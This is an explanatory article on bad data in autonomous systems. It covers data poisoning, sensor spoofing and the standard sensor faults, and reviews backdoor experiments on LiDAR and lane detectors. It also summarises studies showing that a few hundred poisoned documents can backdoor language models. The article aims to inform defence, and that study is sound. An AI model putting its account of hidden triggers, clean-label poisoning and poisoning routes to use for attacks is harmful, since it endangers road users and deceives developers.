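# Data poisoning and faulty sensing as sources of bad data in autonomous systems

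## How autonomous systems get their data and where it can go wrong

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a mobile robot, that measures its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Most such systems use data at two stages. Engineers first fit a model (the program that recognises objects or chooses manoeuvres) to training data, a large set of recorded and labelled examples. Once the machine is in use, the model acts on operating data, which includes live sensor readings and other inputs such as maps and radio messages.

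An autonomous system's data can be bad because someone corrupted it on purpose, or because a sensor failed, drifted or was poorly calibrated from the start. The results can look the same. For example, ten thousand images with unlabelled cyclists could come from a careless contractor or a hostile one. Anyone who has to vouch for a dataset or a vehicle therefore needs to know what route the data takes and where it can go wrong.

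### From the street to the model and back

A test car might approach a cyclist waiting at the kerb thirty metres ahead at dusk. The car carries cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Errors in its data can start in the physical scene. Fog may hide the cyclist from the cameras, or a person may alter the scene. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes how researchers taped a 35 mph sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated as if the limit were 85.

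A LiDAR sensor measures distance by firing a laser pulse and timing its echo. The round trip to an object 30 metres away takes about 200 nanoseconds. Mud on the sensor's window weakens the echo, so a cyclist may be missing from the point cloud. An attacker can also send laser pulses into the receiver, which then registers points where there is no object.

A distance measured by one sensor is of little use until software can align it with measurements from the others. This requires time-stamping and calibration, which establishes each sensor's position and angle in a common frame. *S2R-Bench* (2025), a driving benchmark with real recordings, used a dedicated synchronisation box. Its pulses triggered the camera ten times a second, and a network timing signal kept the LiDAR and two radars on the same clock. The camera was calibrated offline against the LiDAR and against the radar, using a metal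 reflector for the radar. An error of one degree in the LiDAR's angle shifts the measured position of a cyclist thirty metres away by half a metre, and a car at 20 metres per second travels a metre during a timing error of 50 milliseconds. According to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of detection methods, calibration also has to survive vibration, temperature changes, ageing and maintenance. Someone with access to the calibration file could introduce the same one-degree error on purpose, and the point cloud would look no different.

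The car writes the timestamped readings to a log and uploads it. An overloaded disk can drop frames, and an intruder or employee can edit the stored file. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and Australian, British and New Zealand partners, recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. A hash can therefore reveal changes made after it was computed, but it cannot show whether the sensor's readings were correct.

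Nobody labels everything a fleet records, so developers next select which data to use. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts Tesla's supervised driving data at over 9 billion miles in early 2026. It also reports that a "Critic" model at Waymo flags poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles and passes those cases to a simulator for further training. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes Tesla's data collection as event-triggered, followed by automatic annotation and training. If the trigger depends on the model's own detections, a cyclist the model misses may never set it off. An attacker who can guess the trigger, such as hard braking, could also stage that event in front of fleet cars to influence what data the developer collects.

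The next step is labelling. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a scheme for improving driving data and the driving model together, uses rules to draft some of the labels. The rules use lane layout, lane-line crossings and changes in yaw (the direction the car points) to label sideways manoeuvres, and the time gap to the vehicle ahead, traffic signals and speed limits to label speeding up and slowing down. People correct the drafts, and the verified corrections improve both the annotation model and the data for the driving model. An annotator can overlook a cyclist by accident. Rules like these can also cause less visible errors, since a gyroscope with a constant offset could lead them to label a turn that the car never made. A bribed annotator could deliberately leave out every cyclist in a yellow jacket.

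The developer assembles the training set, often with data from outside suppliers. Two suppliers may measure object positions from different points on the car. If the developer merges their data without correcting for the difference, every object from one supplier will be misplaced. A supplier may also secretly add altered examples. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn of both problems in their guidance, and add that inaccurate material can also compromise later models that developers build on the original model.

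Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels, so the model also learns any consistent errors in the examples. If every car in the recording fleet had the same sensor mounting error, the model will have compensated for it and may perform worse with a correctly mounted sensor. An attacker can exploit the same process to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

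Finally, the same kinds of sensors feed the model live data once it is deployed. A bump while parking can knock the LiDAR out of alignment, or a laser at the roadside can make it detect an obstacle that isn't there. No annotators check the data at this stage, and an error can reach the steering within a fraction of a second. In *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues added random noise to the depth camera readings of a simulated drone that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. When the noise had a standard deviation of two metres, the success rate fell from 100 to 82 percent. The average flight time rose from 124 to 262 seconds because the noise made obstacles appear larger and the drone kept replanning. These figures come from one type of noise in a simulator, so they illustrate the mechanism but should not be read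 as failure rates for real drones.

### Deliberate or accidental, training or operating

The cases above can be sorted into a table by whether someone intended the error and by whether it entered the data used to fit the model or the data the deployed system acts on.

| | Training data | Operating data |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Data poisoning: an annotator removes the labels of cyclists in yellow jackets | Sensor spoofing: a roadside laser adds an obstacle to the LiDAR cloud |
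| Accidental | Sensor fault in the recordings: a camera slips in its mount and films for a week at the wrong angle | Sensor fault in operation: a car loses satellite reception in a tunnel |

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what the trained model does. This definition follows the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which uses the term only for attacks at the training stage. When an attacker modifies the inputs of a finished model to change its predictions, NIST calls it evasion. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and must later show it to the deployed system. Other kinds of poisoning work without that second step.

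A sensor fault is an unintended departure of a sensor's output from its specified accuracy. It may pass after a short time, as in the tunnel, or persist until somebody repairs, recalibrates or replaces the sensor. Sensor spoofing means feeding a working sensor false physical signals while the system operates. The word "working" is important. A spoofed LiDAR times the attacker's pulses correctly, so a test of its hardware may find nothing wrong. The taped speed sign belongs in the same cell of the table, but it is a case of evasion, because the camera recorded a real sign accurately. (Popular Science counts it as spoofing, and many writers use the word that loosely.)

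Authors also differ on what counts as poisoning. Wan and colleagues separate random errors from malicious ones, which matches the rows of the table. Their list of fault sources calls data poisoning an attack on "input data", but their text describes an attacker who manipulates part of the training data. Anyone comparing detection tools therefore first needs to know which column an author means.

A problem in one cell of the table can also spread to another. Suppose the roadside laser makes a car brake for an obstacle that does not exist. The hard braking triggers an upload, the selection step marks the clip as interesting, and an automatic labeller draws a box around the phantom obstacle. The clip then goes into the next training set, so spoofed operating data has put false examples into the training data without the attacker breaking into a computer. Whether to call this data poisoning depends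 on the attacker's aim. It is poisoning in the full sense if he was counting on the retraining, but if he wanted only to stop the car, the damage to the training set is a by-product. The difference hardly matters to the developer at first, because the false clips have to be removed either way. Sensor faults can get into the training data by the same route, and more often than not no event draws attention to them. These risks support the rule in the NSA, CISA and FBI guidance that new data or user feedback going into a model must meet the same security standards as the original training data and be verified afresh each time.

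### Errors that are not sensor faults

Much bad data comes from sensors that work as specified. For example, a label error (a missing, misplaced or wrong annotation) can occur on a flawless image, so recalibrating the camera won't fix it.

Bad weather is a harder case because its effect on the readings can resemble a defect. Fog scatters laser light and a low sun washes out an image, but the sensor may still be working as specified for those conditions. Wan and colleagues treated weather effects and sensor faults separately in their drone simulation. Strong brightness lowered the success rate to 96 percent and doubled contrast lowered it to 92 percent, with no fault in the camera. When the weather clears, a healthy sensor's readings recover, while a cracked lens continues to distort them. Recovery alone doesn't prove that a sensor is healthy, though, because a loose connector affected by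 damp could also start working again.

Ordinary changes in the world, such as repainted cycle lanes or a new type of delivery scooter, can also make a model perform worse because its training data no longer matches current conditions. Engineers call this data drift. Unlike sensor drift, in which measurements move away from the true values, data drift occurs even when the measurements are correct. The NSA, CISA and FBI guidance lists data drift as a risk only in the last two stages of a system's life, deployment and operation, but lists maliciously modified data as a risk from the collection stage onwards.

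### Two other maps of the same ground

Researchers in road safety have drawn the boundaries differently. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from an unusual reading in a car's data and ask where it could have come from. They distinguish four sources:

1. A component or subsystem of the vehicle fails, and a healthy sensor registers the failure.
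2. The sensor works but cannot cope with the external environment, such as extreme weather.
3. A cyberattack tampers with the data.
4. The sensor itself has a fault or a design deficiency.

The order follows the industry's safety standards. Component failure falls under functional safety (ISO 26262), which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Failure to cope with the environment falls under "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO 21448), which covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate. Attacks fall under cybersecurity (ISO/SAE 21434). Attacks and bad sensors can each cause hazards of the first two types.

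The first source produces accurate data that can look wrong. If a brake drags and the wheel-speed sensor gives an odd value, that value is correct, and a filter that removes it as an outlier also removes the warning about the brake. The fourth source is broader than "sensor fault" as defined above, since a sensor that meets a poor specification has a design deficiency rather than a fault. All four sources concern readings from a vehicle, so this classification would need to be extended to cover wrong labels and poisoned training sets.

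Zhao and colleagues also express the central difficulty, tracing a symptom in the data to its source, as *s* = *f*(*a*), where *a* is the symptom, *s* is the source and *f* is the mapping from symptom to source. They do not expect this mapping to be one-to-one; a symptom usually has several possible sources. The symptom alone is often not enough to tell which source is responsible, so diagnosis requires knowledge from outside the data, such as how the brake behaves or who had access to the log.

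A second account, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concerns military systems. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) writes that an autonomous system performs as desired only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used to develop and test it. Conflict makes each of these conditions harder to meet. A companion summary, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), lists the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and discrepancies between development and deployment.

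This list sorts data problems by what is wrong with the data, regardless of who or what caused it. "Incorrect or false" covers both a miscalibrated rangefinder and an example from the Popular Science article, a scout robot that takes its position from an enemy-controlled phone mast. The road-vehicle taxonomy only partly captures the discrepancy between development and deployment. The Popular Science article describes a hypothetical camera, trained in desert glare, that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. The camera is not faulty and no one has attacked it, but the system errs because the training data do not match the operating data.

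In a statement that UNIDIR (2021) released with the report, Holland Michel concludes from this that autonomous systems fail in ways that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The term "known unknowns" refers to such failures because one can be sure they will happen without knowing what form they will take. He argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample on which engineers build and verify a system. That makes some failure very likely over a long enough deployment, but not every failure is unforeseeable. Testing can reveal, for example, that a camera confuses trees with people, and soldiers can then watch for that mistake. The road-vehicle map is more useful for identifying causes because its categories point to different remedies. UNIDIR's map is better suited to deciding whether to field a system at all, because the commander has to account for bad data whatever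 its origin.

### Why the cause matters

When a sensor develops a fault, an engineer recalibrates or replaces it, works out when the fault began, and discards or corrects its recordings since that date. Recordings from other cars remain usable unless they share the defect. An attack requires an investigation because the damage is not confined to one sensor or period in the same way. The attacker chose which examples to alter and had reason to hide them, so a search may find only the badly hidden ones. Everything from the same source, whether an annotator, a supplier or an upload account, is suspect until somebody has checked it. Identifying that data requires a record of its provenance, meaning where each piece came from and what was done to it, which is one reason the NSA, CISA and FBI guidance calls for such records. A developer who mistakes an attack for a fault repairs a healthy sensor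 and leaves the attacker's access open, while one who mistakes a fault for an attack may throw away months of good data and leave the faulty sensor producing bad readings.

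## What deliberate poisoning does to a training set

An attacker who can alter training data may want the trained model to perform badly everywhere, to fail on a few chosen inputs, or to fail only when he gives a signal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy introduced above, calls these attacks availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning, respectively. The attacks require different amounts of control over the data, and usually only availability poisoning clearly lowers accuracy on an ordinary test.

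### The forms of poisoning

Availability poisoning aims to make a model unusable by degrading it on inputs of every kind. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples wrong labels, such as marking cyclists as pedestrians. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but, according to Vassilev and colleagues, may need to control the labels of a large percentage of the training set. The model still learns from the correct labels that remain. The damage shows up in standard measures such as accuracy and recall (the share of real objects that the model finds). Other availability attacks leave the labels alone and alter the recordings. *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds* (2024) introduced one that made point-cloud classifiers much worse at handling new data, although the changes to the training examples were hard to see.

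Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few inputs chosen in advance, such as views of one particular junction. An attacker who controls the labels needs only a few mislabelled examples that resemble the target, so researchers have concentrated on the harder case in which the attacker cannot change the labels. Small changes to correctly labelled images can then shift the model's boundary between two classes until the target falls on the wrong side. Overall accuracy barely changes, because a test set of thousands of images may not contain the target.

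A broader version of targeted poisoning attacks a whole subgroup, such as the cyclists in yellow jackets from the earlier example. The attacker needs more poisoned examples for a larger subgroup, but the subgroup's size limits how far the model's test score can fall. If one cyclist in 200 wears a yellow jacket, a model that misses all of them loses half a percentage point of recall on cyclists, a drop that few developers would investigate.

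Backdoor poisoning causes a model to make errors when its input contains a trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the first attack of this type, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Later triggers were less conspicuous. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which sunglasses and earrings activated backdoors in face recognition systems. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the live inputs.

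All these attacks have clean-label variants, in which every altered example still has a label that looks correct, so a reviewer who checks the labels finds nothing to correct. These examples can still teach a model something false. If an attacker attaches an unusual object to a few real cars and annotators label them as cars, the model may learn that the object is a sign of a car, and then report a car when a cyclist carries it.

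Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples, because the attacker cannot put the false association in a label. In tests on images, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) found that two such attacks succeeded on only 48 and 2 percent of triggered inputs when poisoned examples made up a tenth of the target class. The main experiments raised that share to half. Because these are shares of the target class rather than the whole dataset, a "10 percent" clean-label attack in one paper may involve far fewer examples than a 10 percent attack in another.

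### Why a backdoored model passes its test

A test set normally contains no triggers. If *p* is the share of test inputs that do contain one, *a* is the model's accuracy without the trigger and *b* its accuracy with it, the measured accuracy is

*A* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*.

When *p* is zero, the test measures only *a*, which the attacker has tried to leave intact. Even if three images in a test set of 10,000 contained the trigger and the model failed on all of them, accuracy would fall by at most 0.03 percentage points. A larger test set of the same kind wouldn't help, because the trigger would be just as rare in it.

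*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoor attacks on several kinds of classifier for small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker wants, was between 97 and 100 percent. Accuracy on clean digits changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. The largest loss on clean clothing images was 3.3 points, for a simple linear classifier with a fifth of its training data poisoned.

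A model's test score may be about the same whether a backdoor works or fails. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the attack's success rate on a hate speech dataset rose from 0 to 60 percent as the poisoning rate, the share of the training set the attacker controls, rose from 0.5 to 10 percent. Accuracy on clean text stayed at about 90 percent.

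These experiments measured accuracy on clean test data, which a developer may not have. Many developers split one collection at random into training and test parts. If a contractor has left yellow-jacketed cyclists unlabelled throughout the collection, both parts have the same gaps, and a model that ignores these cyclists is scored as correct. Backdoors with altered labels cause the same problem, because triggered images in the test part are also labelled with the attacker's answer. A test set collected and labelled independently avoids this problem, but it still won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to include the trigger. The tools discussed later therefore examine the training data or the model itself.

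### Experiments on driving data

In *MIRAGE* (June 2026), Parsons and Li planted a clean-label backdoor in LiDAR object detectors. Nearly all earlier attacks on such detectors, they write, required the attacker to edit annotations. They left the labels unchanged and added a compact cluster of points to one car in each of 16 frames, or 0.5 percent of the 3,260 training frames, which came from the public driving dataset KITTI. They then continued training PointPillars, a widely used detector, on this set. To test it, they inserted the cluster at 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists in other frames. PointPillars reported a car instead of the person in 73 percent of cases (63 percent for pedestrians and 83 percent for cyclists). In another 26 percent, it reported neither the person nor a car in their place.

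The control experiment makes these figures harder to interpret. Parsons and Li repeated the procedure with a same-sized cluster of randomly placed points. Misclassification as a car fell to 42 percent, but the detector lost the pedestrian or cyclist in every case. The trigger's careful design therefore affected what the detector reported in place of the person, but hardly affected whether it lost the person. A dense lump of points might hide a cyclist from any detector, poisoned or not. Testing the trigger on a detector trained on clean data would settle this, but their main comparison includes only the two poisoned detectors. The 73 percent figure also comes from a single training run and counts cars reported with confidence as low as 0.1.

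On clean frames, the poisoned detector had a mean average precision (a standard detection score) of 57.5, which was 6.1 points below the original model. The control with the random cluster lost 7.7 points. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of the loss to the additional training. They may be right, but a control with the same additional training on clean frames would be better evidence. A developer would probably notice a six-point drop if they had the original model for comparison, but they would have no such baseline if their first model was trained on poisoned data.

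The attack worked less well on SECOND, a detector that divides space into small boxes before it looks for objects. Parsons and Li poisoned 10 percent of the frames and used a looser definition of success, but their designed trigger succeeded 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for a random cluster. The designed trigger did better only when they required a confidence of at least 0.5, succeeding 25.5 percent of the time compared with 8 percent for the random cluster. All of these results come from software. Parsons and Li argue that someone could build the trigger from materials on the market, but they have not built it or placed it in front of a real sensor.

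Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried real objects in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. Their method, DBALD, uses an image generator to add a natural-looking patch of mud or traffic cone to camera images. Depending on the version of the attack, this trigger makes the detected lane lines vanish, shift sideways or turn. The attacker has access to the whole training set and knows which model the developer will use. The attacker evidently changes the lane labels as well, so this is not clean-label poisoning.

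Liao and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the training images. Across four lane detectors, average attack success ranged from 66.5 to 76.4 percent on CULane, a dataset of busy city scenes, and from 80.7 to 95.4 percent on TuSimple, a dataset of highway scenes. These percentages are shares of lane points or whole lanes, so they are not directly comparable with the share of misclassified people in Mirage. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points.

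In the physical trial, Liao and colleagues placed two types of cone on closed roads in four settings and collected 100 images by day and by night. A detector with the lane-shifting backdoor made the intended error at a rate of 57 percent. The same attack reached 74 percent on CULane images, but with mud as the trigger. The trial shows that a real cone can activate a backdoor planted with artificial ones. It tested the detector's output on still images, not a car's steering, and the poisoning was digital.

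The third study concerns a common remedy for scarce data. Developers can train a generative model on the examples they have and use it to produce more. Some researchers had suggested that this also cleans a dataset, because the generator reproduces common features and drops rare, manipulated ones. Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, doubted that this holds for 3D data. They tested it on ModelNet, a collection of computer-drawn shapes, and not on driving recordings. A classifier had to tell two kinds of object apart after training on 1,500 examples of each. The poison consisted of objects of one kind with half of their points missing and their labels unchanged. (A dirty LiDAR window can have a similar effect.)

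At a 40 percent poisoning rate, the attack success rate was 5.8 percent with the ordinary training set and 17.6 percent when a generator trained on the poisoned shapes supplied the examples. Generating more data made the attack about three times as effective. Both figures understate the harm to the attacked class, because Lazrag and colleagues divided the extra misses by all 600 test objects, and only 300 belonged to that class. Its miss rate rose by about 12 percentage points with the ordinary set and 35 with the generated examples. Unlike the effect of a backdoor, this damage was visible on a clean test set.

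Lazrag and colleagues calculated the "operational impact" in the title by entering the success rates into a graph of dependencies between vehicle functions, with some of the weights set by hand. The graph gave a 4 percent probability that the attack would affect the vehicle's decision-making, and 13 percent with generated data. These numbers depend on the chosen weights, and the researchers did not check them in a vehicle or a driving simulator. The useful result is that generated data can spread a defect instead of removing it, at least for these shapes and this generator.

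### Share or number

Researchers usually state the size of an attack as a poisoning rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned. In Mirage, a rate of 0.5 percent meant 16 frames. In a fleet dataset of ten million frames, the same rate would mean 50,000, which would be much harder to get past the developer. Large datasets therefore offer some protection if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned frames, but little if it depends on the number.

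Experiments suggest that the success of a backdoor attack on a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were too few. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

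*SilentCall* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that operate software tools, but with a higher threshold. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even though 750 was almost half of the smallest dataset. Attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000 examples, so the figure of 250 does not hold for all language models. The clean data also unexpectedly kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the unwanted behaviour was no longer hidden.

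A plausible explanation is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't contradict the link between the trigger and the attacker's response. Label flipping is different, because each correctly labelled cyclist counts against the mislabelled ones. This fits Vassilev and colleagues' statement that attacks on a subgroup need poison in proportion to the subgroup's size. The number of poisoned examples may therefore matter most for backdoors, and their share of the training set for general degradation.

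Whether this holds for driving models is an open question. Testing it would require keeping the number of poisoned samples fixed while varying the amount of clean data, and none of the three driving studies did so. Parsons and Li tried nine poisoning rates from 0.1 to 15 percent and found that attack success levelled off at rates between 5 and 10 percent. But they used the same KITTI frames throughout, so the number and share of poisoned samples rose together. *CIS-BA* (2025), which used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger for a camera-based object detector, has the same limitation. Its attack success levelled off at poisoning rates above 0.9 percent.

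The DBALD results happen to allow a comparison between different numbers of poisoned images. Ten percent of the training images is about 8,800 in CULane and 360 in TuSimple, and the attack worked better on TuSimple. This shows that a large number of poisoned images does not guarantee success, but not that the number is irrelevant, because city scenes are harder to attack for other reasons. The number of poisoned samples can also understate how often a model is trained on the trigger. PointPillars went through its 16 poisoned frames about 40 times during the additional training. There is no basis for applying the figure of 250 to a LiDAR detector, but a developer of driving models would also be unwise to assume that more clean data will dilute a backdoor.

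### Routes in and documented cases

Public datasets let an attacker reach many developers at once. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public data used for training. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists public datasets, web scraping, open-source platforms and the model supply chain as points of attack. Lazrag and colleagues also assume that the attacker contributes altered point clouds to public datasets, which others later download.

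Unlike most outsiders, labelling contractors control the labels. Souly and colleagues mention that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply examples for the later training of language models, though the feasibility of this has been studied less. Parsons and Li think an attack through driving labels is implausible, since outside annotations are reviewed and companies that label in house control the process tightly. How much protection this offers depends on what the reviewers look for. They would probably catch a van labelled as a pedestrian, but a missing box around a distant cyclist looks like an ordinary oversight. To detect the attack, they would have to notice that the cyclists with missing boxes all wear the same jacket.

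When a fleet uploads recordings, an attacker may control only what the vehicles record. Parsons and Li describe someone who places an object where data-collection cars drive past, so that the developer records and labels it. Some fleets could instead use federated learning, in which each vehicle trains a local copy of the model and sends in changes to the model, not recordings. A compromised vehicle can then send harmful changes, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as model poisoning. An attacker usually needs to compromise a large percentage of the participants to degrade the shared model. Planting a backdoor requires fewer, but most such backdoors fade if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly.

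A developer can also import a backdoor with a pre-trained model, and inspecting the developer's own dataset will not reveal it. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane detector on clean images for 50 rounds, the attack's success rate fell only from 74 to 64 percent.

The real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues document used simpler methods. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay through their conversations with it, and the company withdrew it within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Someone also submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, causing the service to misclassify that family. The list runs to March 2025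 and includes no attacks on vehicles, drones or robots.

In all three cases, anyone could submit data and the model kept learning from it after release. Fleet uploads most closely resemble this, especially where software labels the recordings and retraining is routine. Researchers have described a comparable attack on the detectors that protect industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors because the plant's signals drift, and an attacker who imitates corrupted sensor signals during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

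Poisoning a fleet's training data takes more effort than poisoning a spam filter's. An attacker can send a million emails from a desk, but a recording car has to drive past the attacker's object, and the developer then has to select that recording for training. Vassilev and colleagues consider real-world poisoning difficult because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The documented cases are also a poor guide to how often backdoors occur. Tay's failure was public within hours, whereas a backdoor in a lane detector would cause no incident until someone put the trigger in its view, and investigators might then blame the crash on a worn road marking.

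## What faulty sensors do to recorded and live data

Unlike a poisoner, who picks which examples to alter, a faulty sensor alters whatever it measures until somebody notices. The errors usually follow one of a few regular patterns. Engineers describe these patterns with simple formulas, which they also use to add artificial faults to good recordings and study the effect.

### The standard faults

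*Fault Injector*, a software package from the Virginia Tech National Security Institute (VTNSI), adds faults to sensor data. Its documentation, *Supported Fault Types & Mathematical Background*, gives formulas for offset, drift, noise, stuck values and missing data. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (Wang, Masoud and Khojandi, 2020) uses a similar list for speed, acceleration and position sensors, which also includes the "short", a single abrupt jump better known as a spike. The table below lists all these faults, plus wrong timing and wrong calibration. In the table, *xᵢ* is the true value at reading *i*, *yᵢ* is the value the sensor reports, and the example is a car that speeds up steadily.

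| Fault | Formula | Reported speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | *yᵢ* = *xᵢ* | 10.0, 10.2, 10.4, 10.6, 10.8 |
| Offset | *yᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *b* | 10.5, 10.7, 10.9, 11.1, 11.3 |
| Drift, starting at reading *s* | *yᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *r*(*i* − *s*) | 10.0, 10.3, 10.6, 10.9, 11.2 |
| Added noise | *yᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *εᵢ*, with *εᵢ* random | 10.3, 9.9, 10.5, 10.7, 10.6 |
| Stuck value | *yᵢ* = *c* | 10.2, 10.2, 10.2, 10.2, 10.2 |
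| Dropout | no *yᵢ* | 10.0, 10.2, –, –, 10.8 |
| Spike | *yᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *b* for one or a few readings | 10.0, 10.2, 47.0, 10.6, 10.8 |
| Wrong timing (one reading late) | *yᵢ* = *xᵢ₋₁* | 9.8, 10.0, 10.2, 10.4, 10.6 |
| Wrong calibration (scale 5 percent too high) | *yᵢ* = 1.05*xᵢ* | 10.5, 10.7, 10.9, 11.1, 11.3 |

After rounding, the offset and the calibration error give the same five readings. Their readings differ once the car stops, because the sensor with the offset then reads 0.5 m/s and the one with the calibration error reads zero. The late readings also look like an offset, of −0.2 m/s, but only while the car's acceleration stays constant. Drift is easy to mistake for real movement, because a working sensor would give the same readings in a car that accelerated harder.

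The package has a guide to each fault. *Offset Fault* lists calibration errors, misalignment and sudden environmental changes as common causes, and *Drift Fault* lists ageing, temperature and loss of calibration. *Normal Noise Fault* lists electromagnetic interference, heat, vibration and partly degraded hardware as possible sources of noise. *Stuck Value Fault* attributes frozen readings to broken hardware, software errors or saturation, when the true value is outside the sensor's range.

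These formulas describe a single number that changes over time. A camera or LiDAR produces thousands of numbers at once, so the same faults look different in its data. The last column below covers inertial sensors, which are the gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure rotation and acceleration.

| Fault | Camera | LiDAR | Satellite positioning | Inertial sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Every pixel is too bright | Every distance is 10 cm too long | Every position is 2 m too far east | The gyroscope reports a slow turn in a parked car |
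| Drift | Focus softens as the lens warms | The distance error grows as the unit warms | The error grows as correction data go out of date | The gyroscope's offset changes with temperature |
| Noise | The image is grainy | A flat wall looks rough | Positions scatter between readings | Vibration disturbs the acceleration readings |
| Stuck value | The same frame repeats | One laser channel always gives the same distance | The receiver repeats its last position | Acceleration stays at the sensor's maximum |
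| Dropout | Frames are missing | A dead channel leaves a gap in the cloud | There is no position in a tunnel | Readings are missing |
| Spike | One frame is corrupted | A point appears in empty air | The position jumps 50 m and back | One reading is physically impossible |
| Wrong timing | A frame carries a late timestamp | All points of a sweep carry the same time | The position arrives 200 ms late | Readings are out of step with the camera |
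| Wrong calibration | The camera points one degree left of its recorded angle | The whole cloud tilts | The software has the wrong antenna position | The sensor sits crooked, so braking looks partly sideways |

Small offsets are most harmful in inertial sensors, because software adds up the sensors' readings to calculate the vehicle's position. A constant acceleration error *b* becomes a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.05 m/s² makes the position wrong by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and by 90 metres after a minute, unless another sensor corrects it.

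Anyone who uses such software to test a model should check how the software sets the size of a fault. VTNSI makes the offset a fixed fraction of the signal's average. A gyroscope's signal averages close to zero on a straight road, so it would receive almost no offset, even though offsets are among the most harmful gyroscope faults. VTNSI also has no delay fault. ros2-fault-injection, a tool for the robot software framework ROS 2, can delay or drop a robot's position messages. It can also leave a position unchanged but alter its stated uncertainty, which software uses to decide how much weight to give the reading.

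### Why the same fault ruins one feature and spares another

Software usually condenses a machine's sensor readings into features before a monitoring model receives them. These features include the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). If a sensor reports 8, 10, 12 and 10, the mean is 10 and the variance is 2. An offset of 3 turns the readings into 11, 13, 15 and 13, which raises the mean to 13 and leaves the variance at 2. Noise of +1, −1, +1 and −1 turns the original readings into 9, 9, 13 and 9, which leaves the mean at 10 but raises the variance to 3.

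The general rule follows from treating the signal as a random variable *S*. An offset *b* gives

mean(*S* + *b*) = mean(*S*) + *b* and var(*S* + *b*) = var(*S*),

because every reading moves by the same amount as the mean and its distance from the mean stays the same. Noise *ε* with mean zero and variance *τ*² gives

mean(*S* + *ε*) = mean(*S*) and var(*S* + *ε*) = var(*S*) + *τ*² + 2cov(*S*, *ε*).

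If the noise is independent of the signal, the last term, the covariance, is zero and the variance rises by exactly *τ*². The error from a wrong scale factor is not independent, because it is largest when the signal is largest, and it changes both the mean and the variance. Readings from a sensor stuck at 10 would have the correct mean in this example but a variance of zero.

In *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, presented at the 2025 conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society, Adams, DeCollo and colleagues tested how sensor faults affect a trained model. They used 2,205 public recordings from a hydraulic system with 17 sensors that measured pressure, temperature, flow, vibration and other quantities. The model classified the condition of one of four parts, such as whether the pump had no leak, a small leak or a severe one. The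 researchers added offsets or noise only to the training recordings and tested the model on clean ones. This imitates a developer who trains a model on data from a rig with faulty sensors, then installs it on machines with working ones.

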